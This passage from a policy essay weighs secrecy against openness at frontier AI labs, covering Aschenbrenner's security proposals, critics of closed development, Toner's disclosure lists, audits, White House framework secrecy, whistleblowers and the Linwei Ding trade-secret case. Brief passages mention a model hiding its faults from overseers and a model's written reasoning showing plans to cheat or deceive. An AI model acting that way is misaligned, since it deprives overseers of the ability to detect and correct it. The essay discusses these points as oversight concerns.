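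A lab has a commercial reason to stop publishing, as Aschenbrenner thinks the country needs it to do, because withholding papers keeps its ideas from competitors and saves its researchers some writing. So although the shared-benefit problem might lead labs to spend too little on security, it isn't a reason to think they publish too much.

### The trading-firm comparison

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematical models to find profitable trades, as evidence that private companies can keep valuable ideas secret. He says several people in the business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could eliminate nearly all of their firm's edge. Yet he told Patel that these firms often keep their edge for years or even decades.

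Trading firms and AI labs both depend on ideas small enough to carry in somebody's head. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Amodei valued some AI secrets that are only a few lines long at $100 million. If such ideas always leaked, trading firms could not stay profitable for long by relying on them.

Still, the evidence is a handful of private conversations, and firms whose secrets leaked may no longer exist to be asked. More importantly, trading firms mainly have to guard against other trading firms. Aschenbrenner uses the comparison only to show that labs could resist ordinary commercial spying. He says private companies can't withstand a state's full effort, and notes that Russian hackers had recently stolen the emails of Microsoft executives.

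He thought labs could come closer to the trading firms' level of secrecy by letting fewer people see the details. By his account, thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at any one lab needed to know exactly how a given breakthrough worked.

### What he asks labs to do

Most of Aschenbrenner's proposals are about securing methods. He wants labs to adopt the practices of secretive hedge funds straight away, and to vet, separate and closely monitor the people who know the key details. As Chinese efforts grow, he wants much harsher measures:

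- researchers who work in sealed rooms built for handling classified information
- security clearances, regular integrity tests and limits on employees' freedom to leave
- data centres with no connection to outside networks and with guards like those at a military base
- frequent test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

He thinks labs could not do this without the government, which can vet employees more intensively and threaten people with prison for leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in their RAND report. They wrote that theft of methods could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary, and that labs might need government help to reach the highest levels of protection. But they thought most leading labs could start on the lower levels immediately, and they declined to judge whether the stricter measures were worth the cost.

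Aschenbrenner reports that the leading labs had already stopped publishing, so he doesn't ask them to. He plainly approves, and told Patel that published work was the reason China could make good models and that real secrecy would be "a huge edge". In the wartime example he admires, a scientist also agreed not to publish. But in 2024 he complained that labs had given up openness without gaining secrecy. He joked in a footnote that they were hiding their advances from American researchers while sharing them with Chinese ones.

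So anyone who cites him in favour of withholding papers uses only part of his argument. He thinks a method is worth hiding if the lab can hide it, and most of the chapter is about how badly the labs were failing to do so.

### Restricting publication by law

Some people would go further and consider government limits on what researchers may publish. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments and developers "may need to restrict what information can be published", above all the most dangerous algorithmic secrets. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues as it is.

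They don't draft a law. Their paper is a list of questions for other researchers, and one of them is which legal precedents might apply. They suggest looking at several:

- the rules for handling classified information
- the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the US government order inventors to keep patent applications secret
- the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons counts as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen came up with it
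- prior restraint, meaning government orders that block publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow
- export controls on weapons technology

They also ask what such measures would cost, and whether anything can limit the spread of a secret after somebody has released it.

Aschenbrenner wants secrecy to help the United States win the race to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher consider an American race unacceptably dangerous, and want secrecy to support a different plan. They want countries to build the means to halt AI development together, mainly by tracking the chips that large training runs need. Better methods undermine that plan because they reduce the number of chips required. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every eight months, a limit that is just strict enough today will be eight times too loose in two years.

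For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a new method comes from California or Beijing, or whether it spreads through theft or publication. Barnett and Scher even ask how governments might use rules, funding or social norms to discourage research into more efficient methods altogether.

A law against publishing such methods would mainly affect university researchers and companies that release their work openly, who have strong reasons to publish. It would change little at the leading labs Aschenbrenner had in mind, because they already withhold their best methods for commercial reasons.

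Barnett and Scher also raise a possible drawback to secrecy that Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't include. They ask whether very strong security would make it harder for countries to see how far their rivals have got, which they may need to do to verify an agreement or avoid a panic.

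## The case that secrecy hurts allies more than spies

Many critics of secrecy agree with Aschenbrenner that China wants American AI methods and knows how to steal them. But they argue that spies never depended on papers, so when a lab stops publishing, it hurts the university researchers, start-ups and companies in friendly countries that did. Critics also argue that a country stays ahead by inventing quickly, and that work outsiders can't read contains more mistakes. Both arguments could hold even if labs had perfect security.

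### Determined states will get the secrets anyway

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against calls to close AI models to keep them from China in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter from July 2024. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, which anyone could download. Zuckerberg said closing models wouldn't work because America's adversaries were very good at espionage, a model could fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies were far from being able to stop such a theft. If every lab kept its models closed, he expected a few big companies and hostile states to have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

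He was writing about weights, which a company can release without explaining how it made them. But Meta also published a long paper on how it built Llama 3.1, and the argument applies at least as well to methods, because they are smaller than weights and are kept in more places.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had gone further that March, in an online quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended its decision to publish less. In a passage that *Situational Awareness* quotes, Andreessen compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese, said that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported that he wasn't serious when he called for the government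 to nationalise OpenAI at once. Andreessen wanted to show that closed development was foolish, and to mock people like Khosla as "AI authoritarians".

If Andreessen was right about the nightly downloads, a lab that withholds a paper hides the method from nearly everyone except China. Aschenbrenner makes the same point when he jokes that labs share their advances with Chinese researchers but not American ones. Yet he quotes Andreessen to argue for much stricter security. Weak security can be a reason to give up on secrecy or to strengthen security, depending on whether stronger security would work.

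Aschenbrenner himself gives some evidence that secrecy and tighter security might not stop rivals. He cites a security expert who estimated that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI even after a private company's crash programme to improve its security. He also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. Even if a lab leaves the important methods out of a paper, recruiters can use the names on it to find people who know them.

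He answers that China wasn't yet trying as hard as it could. In 2024 he thought the Chinese leadership had not fully grasped what AI might become, so labs only had to stay ahead of the spying that China was actually doing. This is a sensible approach to security in general, but it makes the policy depend on how interested China is. The commentator Richard Hanania argued that Aschenbrenner's campaign could raise that interest, because Chinese officials might start treating AI as a military priority once American officials did. Hanania preferred to improve security at the labs quietly.

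Defenders of secrecy can also argue that stealing a method is harder than reading about it. A spy may get only part of the method, or code with no explanation, and the spy's employers have to get it to the right engineers without exposing their source. A paper explains the idea clearly and reaches every lab on the same day, including labs in countries that have no spies at AI companies. A lab with poor security may therefore still keep some knowledge from its rivals by not publishing.

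How much withholding research denies China depends on what share of the unpublished work gets there, and how soon. Withholding mainly hurts everybody else if most of the work arrives within weeks, but it works fairly well if a tenth arrives a year late. Neither Zuckerberg nor Andreessen offered an estimate, and Andreessen called his claim an assumption.

How much friendly researchers lose also depends on what is kept secret. A technique for keeping 100,000 chips working together is of little use to a professor who has eight. A method that halves the computing needed for a good model would help that professor a great deal, and it would help a Chinese lab short of chips for the same reason.

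### What Meta did with its newer models

Meta has since stopped releasing its best models. In a July 2025 post, Zuckerberg gave the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution about open-sourcing models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model and withheld its architecture and code, though it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026).

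Zuckerberg returned to the case for openness in August with a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, about whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will be able to use it. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Zuckerberg wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones and opposed restricting access to foreign models. On the same day as the essay, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop and distilled from the closed Muse Spark. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) pointed out that users could download and alter Glimmer but would not get everything used to make it.

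When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it announced its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. A few days later it released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size and explains how to run it, but doesn't describe how Meta trained it.

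The licence also has limits, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. A company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to deploy the model, products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept rules on how they use it. The licence allows internal research.

Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Wang also expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed the spread of its core principles abroad.

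Meta's change of policy doesn't prove that Zuckerberg's argument was wrong, and it is better evidence about Meta's business than about whether spies can get into its offices. He argued that thieves can take any closed model, so closing the best ones does little to keep them from China. Meta seems to have stopped believing this, but Wang didn't say what he meant by security, and he may have been thinking of criminals misusing a model that anyone can download. Meta may also have changed its policy to make money. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said that Meta, unlike its rivals, didn't make its living by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. The Star reports that Meta later put more effort into models it could charge for.

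Lambert does give some evidence of how closed development hurts American users. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have beaten the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, two American models released that week. Until then, an American university group that wanted to study the inner workings of a strong model had to use a Chinese one. Even Muse Spark Open trails the best Chinese open-weight models.

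### A lead comes from speed

Zuckerberg's letter also described decentralised, open innovation as the main American advantage over China. A panel of the US National Academies made a similar argument in 1982, when it said the country's best protection against Soviet spies was to keep making advances. On this view, a secret loses value every month, so a country should worry less about guarding its current methods than about finding new ones quickly.

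Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage lay in its staff, in what they had learned together, and in a culture that produced new ideas. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work and openness earns a company respect.

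Liang had made his money in quantitative trading, the industry that Aschenbrenner admires for its secrecy, so he knew how valuable a secret could be. He also had reasons to argue against secrecy in AI, since DeepSeek was behind the American labs and so would gain from a norm of openness and have less to give away.

Openness could speed up research. Outsiders improve a published method, and the original lab gets the improvement free. Labs that publish can more easily hire researchers who want credit for their work. Labs also waste less time repeating each other's failures. A country can gain from publication even when the company that publishes doesn't. After Google published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT and became one of Google's most serious competitors, but American AI as a whole moved faster. Chinese labs also used the transformer.

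A simple model shows when speed matters more than secrecy. Suppose a rival invents nothing itself and copies every American method *L* months after the inventors start to use it. The American advantage then stays at 2^(*L*/*h*), where *h* is the halving time in months. Secrecy makes *L* longer, but if the critics are right, it also slows research, which makes *h* longer. The advantage grows only if secrecy increases *L* by a larger proportion than it increases *h*.

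The 10% slowdown in Aschenbrenner's example would raise the halving time from 8 months to 8.9. Secrecy would make up for that if it lengthened the delay from 6 months to more than 6.7, which is a small increase. If secrecy slowed research by a third, the delay would have to grow to more than 9 months, which is much harder to achieve.

The case for speed depends on openness making a large difference to research, and Aschenbrenner denies that it does. He wrote in 2024 that practically all progress in frontier methods was happening inside the labs and that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant". If he is right, cutting universities off from the labs' methods would not slow the country down much. But he gives no data, and he was describing universities after the leading labs had stopped sharing their methods with them. Academics also had far fewer chips than the labs. Secrecy may be part of the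 reason they contributed little, in which case their small contribution is a poor argument for more secrecy.

A lab can also get most of the benefits of openness by reading other labs' papers and publishing none of its own. If all labs outside China do this, there is little left to read except what Chinese labs publish. The shared-benefit problem that Aschenbrenner saw in security may also lead each lab to publish too little.

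Liang's own estimate, given in his interview, is a better argument against his position than anything Aschenbrenner wrote. He said the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to less efficient model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a fourfold gap equals 16 months of progress. He didn't say how much of the gap came from secrecy, as opposed to experience or better engineers. But even a temporary advantage for its rivals can matter a good deal to a company that can't buy enough chips.

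Settling this dispute would require knowing how much a lab's research slows when it and its competitors stop publishing, and how many months secrecy delays rivals in getting the same methods. American models have kept improving quickly since the labs became more secretive, which counts against the claim that secrecy cripples research. It doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown, because the labs were also buying enormous numbers of chips and nobody knows how fast they would have progressed with open publication.

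### Hidden work gets less checking

Computer security experts have long objected to secrecy, and they use "security by obscurity" as an insult for systems that are safe only as long as nobody knows how they work. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not need secrecy and that the enemy should be able to capture it without causing trouble.

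A cipher has a method, which turns readable text into code, and a key, such as a word or number, that sets how the method works for a particular message. An army has to give the method to thousands of people, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or a manual. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated this assumption as "The enemy knows the system being used." After a capture, the army has to replace its whole system if the messages were safe only while the method was secret, but if their safety depends only on the key, it can change the key that evening.

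Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can help, because an attacker who doesn't know how a well-built system works has to find out first. They object to relying on secrecy for two reasons. A flaw exists even if nobody has published it, so hiding the design may give its owner false confidence. Secrecy also keeps out friendly experts who might have found the flaw before an enemy did. Researchers who publish an attack also teach other designers what to avoid.

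Some of this applies directly to AI labs. A filter that stops a model from helping someone make a weapon should work even when the attacker knows its design, and so should the defences on a lab's network.

A lab that withholds a training method wants to keep other people from having it, not to make a system safe through obscurity. An army can publish its cipher because its keys and messages remain secret, but a lab that publishes its best training method gives away the very thing others would steal. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives no reason to publish the method, which corresponds to the message rather than the cipher.

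Kerckhoffs does offer a warning about depending on such secrets, because he wanted armies to rely on something small that they could replace quickly. A training method may be small, but a lab that loses one can't replace it the next day. This is a reason not to stake a country's whole lead on keeping methods hidden, though not a reason to publish them, and it brings the argument back to speed.

The objection about checking does not depend on Kerckhoffs, because outsiders do correct published research. DeepMind's 2022 finding about oversized models, for example, corrected the formulas that OpenAI had published in 2020. OpenAI might have found the mistake by itself, but it and several other labs had already used a lot of computing power on oversized models. The correction was also available to every Chinese lab as soon as DeepMind published it. Nearly everyone is better off if rivals hear about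 a mistake that makes a model dangerous, but publicly correcting one that makes training expensive also saves rivals money.

Outsiders also have to be able to check the work. Hall and colleagues cite security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Few people outside the big labs have enough chips to repeat a frontier training run, so the people best able to check a new method would often be competitors.

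Those who favour secrecy can propose showing the work to a few trusted reviewers. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to give more technical detail to selected outside parties, and METR saw evidence at Anthropic that the company later kept from the public. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish. AI methods may never be published, though, and then nobody else can check the reviewers' work. Open weights offer a partial alternative, since outsiders can test how a model behaves without knowing how its maker trained it. Meta says releases like Muse Spark Open help safety work across the field. But a researcher who finds a fault in such a model may not be able to tell which part of the training caused it.

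The choice between invited reviewers and open publication depends on how many serious flaws the invited reviewers miss. A lab could measure this at little risk by having them review methods it no longer uses, then publishing those methods and counting the serious flaws that only the wider public catches.

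## The case for protecting training methods while disclosing risks

Toner accepts that Chinese companies are taking American AI technology and wants labs to defend it better. But in the same Senate testimony, she argued that worries about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" to hold back information that would help governments and the public understand AI's risks. She thinks labs can protect their technology and still disclose risks, because regulators mostly need different information from what competitors want.

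### Two lists

Toner treats as sensitive anything that explains how to build a model, such as details of its architecture, its training recipe and its full datasets, along with the model itself. She names five kinds of information that labs should share:

- Results of tests of a model's abilities and risks. Companies now release these when and how they like, which leaves the government poorly informed about how fast AI is advancing.
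- The goals that developers train a model to pursue, including how it should weigh free speech against avoiding hate speech. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a version of this.
- The company's reasons for thinking its precautions are good enough, known as a safety case. Toner would accept a general version without the most sensitive details.
- How much the company uses AI to do its own research. Many researchers think this could start a feedback loop in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and Toner doesn't want that to happen in secret.
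- Warnings from employees about dangers to the public.

Toner thinks AI labs can disclose risks without disclosing their training methods, much as a carmaker can publish crash-test results without publishing the design of its engine. But she describes the sensitive information only in broad categories, and RAND declined to say which insights deserve protection, so neither provides the short list of methods a lab would need to guard.

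Her point that company secrets are already exposed to spies means that disclosure adds less risk than it seems to. If there is an 80% chance that China has already stolen a document, publishing it helps China only in the remaining 20% of cases. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that security experts at major labs told him the Chinese government had probably already got in. His account is second-hand, but it suggests that some of the people guarding the secrets would estimate a high chance of theft.

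This argument gets weaker as labs follow Toner's other advice and improve their security. If they cut the chance of theft from 80% to 20%, publishing the same document would help China in 80% of cases instead of 20%. The calculation also leaves out every other country and competitor that would gain access through publication, including those with no spies at the labs.

### Three ways to disclose

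A company can disclose information without publishing it. Toner distinguishes between telling the public, the government and an independent auditor. Publication informs the most people, but may be a bad idea for commercially or militarily sensitive facts. She would send the government the results of tests that bear directly on national security, such as tests of whether a model can help someone hack a network or build a biological weapon. An auditor can work in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement, so sensitive documents stay largely under the company's control.

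Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, develop the third option in detail. They argue that publication alone can't establish whether a lab is safe, because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened a bad result. They want auditors to see a model's internals and how the lab trained it, information Toner would keep from the public. A lab could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or use AI to summarise it. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one.

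Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so auditors have to take some of what a lab tells them on trust. They may also go easy on a company that pays them. The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and labs.

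Sharing information with auditors and officials also gives spies more people to recruit and more computers to hack. An auditor who reads documents inside the lab adds less risk than a government office that keeps its own copies. An audit can reduce the risk of theft if it finds weaknesses before a spy does. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists what mattered most for AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, and ways to audit AI companies and systems ranked seventh. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits.

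### When national security covers everything

People who want to protect training methods but disclose risks worry that officials and companies will cite security to hide information that has little to do with those methods. In 2026 the White House refused to publish its rules for reviewing AI models.

On June 2, President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order classified the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold that decides which models the framework covers. It did not classify the framework itself, Axios reported in *White House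 finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but a White House official told the outlet that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details, which left American allies and outside researchers guessing. The reason for the secrecy was unclear at that point. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) suggested that it might be national security, or that officials might not want comments from outside experts.

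The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages that included the seven-page framework. It said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office also cited a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Most of the records were messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The office said it had taken those names from confidential customer lists.

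The office may have had good reasons to hide some of this. The framework might reveal the classified threshold, and the office may have worried more about hackers than about spies. But nothing in its descriptions of the records suggests that any of them explains how a lab trains its models, and it said it could not separate out any part for release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had suggested a narrower rule in August. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), he said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

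More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. They granted in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy argues that the secrecy matters for oversight because the government is now choosing which companies can release their models and which customers get access. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying the rules fairly without being able to read them.

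The government has also reportedly stopped publishing test results, the first item on Toner's list. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) covered reports that the administration had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible", in a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He agreed that adversaries might steal American technology, but pointed out that the centre's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so withholding such reports could help a Chinese company.

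The centre still wasn't publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress had been asking why since August, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### The danger of building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) made a broader argument against secrecy. He expected that the first lab to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to speed up research. He guessed that labs already took three to nine months to announce a new capability.

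During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak information. Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably trust a system that was hiding its faults. If the system worked as intended, its owners would have enough power to be tempted to abuse it.

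He also describes how the espionage argument could silence critics. In his scenario, a lab's leaders tell the president that their technology is extremely dangerous and that they need help to keep it from China. When an employee later reports a safety problem, the president's first thought is that the employee is a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make labs race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn what was happening even if the American public didn't. He still wants to keep model weights from terrorists, but he wants labs to publish their internal models' test scores and a safety case that employees can criticise freely, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models. He guesses that this would put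 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on checking the models.

That goes well beyond Toner's proposal and carries more risk. Ten thousand outside accounts would give a rival many chances to distil a model that isn't on sale yet, and Toner says labs have had mixed success in catching misuse of their products. Even if Kokotajlo is right about Chinese spies, he may underestimate the effect on other American labs, which might not know how far ahead the leading lab was until it published its scores.

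The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* starts from a similar concern and recommends a narrower remedy. The institute supports keeping powerful AI capabilities from America's adversaries, but warns that the best models are available only to lab employees and can escape government testing. It wants companies to disclose such models at any stage of development. Telling only the government would address the gap in testing, though it wouldn't involve the thousands of outside researchers Kokotajlo wants.

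### Whistleblowers

If labs and officials decide together what counts as secret, the public may depend on employees to reveal hidden dangers. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

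Toner asked Congress to pass a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the hearing. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers people who report "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as "AI violations", so it could protect an engineer who warns that a lab is vulnerable to theft. Workers could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. A worker whose employer retaliated could win reinstatement and double back pay. Workers can use these channels without publishing secrets, which answers part of the worry that protecting whistleblowers means protecting leaks.

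Grassley's bill was still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after he introduced it. California has passed its own protections, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Better security could also make whistleblowing harder. Toner wants clearer legal permission for labs to vet and closely monitor employees with access to important secrets. Software that catches a spy copying files will also catch an employee collecting evidence for Congress. A lab that follows her advice on monitoring therefore needs a reporting channel that its security team can't block or watch.

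### Where risks and methods overlap

Some information belongs on both of Toner's lists. Training on human feedback makes models behave better, but also makes them far more useful. A lab that discovered a similar technique today could follow Toner by publishing the behaviour it wanted and keeping the training method secret. Outsiders would then know the lab's aim but could not judge whether the training was likely to work.

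An auditor could read the training method and report on it, but couldn't let other labs use it. That matters if the technique prevents serious accidents, because Americans would be safer if Chinese labs used it too. Toner's lists leave open how much extra capability is worth giving a rival for that safety. Amodei favours publishing safety techniques, so at least one lab is willing to give rivals some.

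The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers raises a similar problem. It may reveal that the model is planning to cheat or deceive someone, but a competitor can also use it as training data. A few dozen excerpts can show the public that a problem exists, but copying a model takes far more (the distillation attempts that Anthropic reported involved over 16 million exchanges). A lab could therefore publish excerpts and let auditors search the rest. The auditors should choose the excerpts, since the lab would be tempted to pick flattering ones.

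Evidence about how much AI is speeding up research is harder to divide into parts to publish and parts to protect. Toner wants labs to share it, but Anthropic redacted this kind of evidence from METR's study. A lab can publish the overall speed-up without describing the experiments behind it, but readers then have little way to check the number. An auditor who has seen all the evidence can at least tell them whether the public version is misleading.

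People who favour tighter secrecy can object that Toner's approach discloses too much. Rivals can learn from a test score that something is possible, and so which line of research is worth pursuing. If labs now wait three to nine months before announcing a capability, as Kokotajlo guesses, prompt disclosure would give rivals that much more notice. Aschenbrenner thinks even six months could matter enormously. Someone who agrees with him would send most test results to the government alone. The public would then have to trust officials who in October 2026 wouldn't release a single page about their own review process.

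People who favour openness doubt that anyone can maintain Toner's distinction between training methods and risks, because the owner of a secret usually decides what is sensitive. She would let labs remove "especially sensitive details" from a safety case but doesn't define the phrase, so a cautious lawyer could apply it to nearly anything. Her distinction also doesn't help the university researchers and friendly companies who wanted the methods themselves.

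The freedom-of-information lawsuit suggests one way to limit the stretching of security as a reason for secrecy. The cyber director's office had to list every record it withheld and give a legal reason for each, so outsiders know that a seven-page framework exists. A lab that redacts a safety report could publish a similar list that describes each missing passage in general terms and gives the reason for removing it. An auditor could then check whether the reasons were true.

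## The Google engineer convicted of taking AI secrets

Aschenbrenner, Zuckerberg and Toner disagree about openness, but they all think China can get secrets out of American AI companies. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers while trying to start a business in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing them.

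### A second career in China

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job included making graphics chips (GPUs) work efficiently for AI and gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them.

The Wire China (2026), which sent a reporter to the trial, describes Ding as an engineer who wanted a bigger career. Starting in 2021, a recruiter put him in touch with six companies in China. One turned him down because he didn't have enough experience with GPUs. Another worried that Google engineers might struggle elsewhere because Google built so much of its own infrastructure.

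In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and the same month he began uploading Google's documents to a personal cloud account. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He kept uploading documents until 2 May 2023, although the theft charges cover only the period up to 17 April.

In August 2022, Rongshu's head asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. When the head asked whether any of it was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not confidential once a person had left the job. The law lets people take their skills to a new job, but Ding still worked for Google and had copies of the documents.

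Ding spent that winter in China raising money for Rongshu. Three large investment firms turned the project down, one of them because the pitch left out too many technical details. He then left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for joining thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that funds and trains start-ups, took a 7% stake. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In a document that month, the company said it had experience with Google's system and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

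### How Google found out

Google logged its employees' network activity, and software and analysts checked the logs for signs of trouble. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the contents of documents instead of moving the originals.

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded another 66 files from China, and this time Google noticed. Six days later an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material he held. The Wire China reports that the investigator then closed the case.

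Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google received a tip about his pitch to investors. It cut off his access, searched its records and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google had a record of the first upload for 19 months before it understood what Ding was doing. The think tank FDD (2026) noted that Google's security measures didn't prevent the theft but gave investigators enough evidence to bring charges. Nobody looked at that evidence until Ding had described his plans to an audience of investors, and if he had kept quiet, he would probably have been in Beijing nine days later.

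### What was in the files

The indictment lists seven categories of alleged secrets. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), the AI chip Google designs for itself: the chip's internal specifications, the machines and larger systems built around it, and the software that distributes work across many chips. Two cover the machines and software Google built around GPUs, which it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the card's software.

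None of the seven covers model weights, training data or a method for training a language model. The indictment lists specifications and design documents, and doesn't describe any of the material as finished software. Some of the software designs might count as algorithmic insights under RAND's broad definition, but they are far from the training breakthroughs that Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard.

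Prosecutors said Ding's files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). FDD thought Chinese firms could use systems like those Ding worked on to make up for their weaker hardware.

The GPU and networking documents were probably more useful to a start-up than the TPU designs, because few companies could get a chip like the TPU manufactured. An early version of Ding's business plan involved buying Nvidia chips.

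Accounts of the case give very different figures for how much he took, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files alleged in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files alleged in the second indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said he transferred in 2022 and 2023 |
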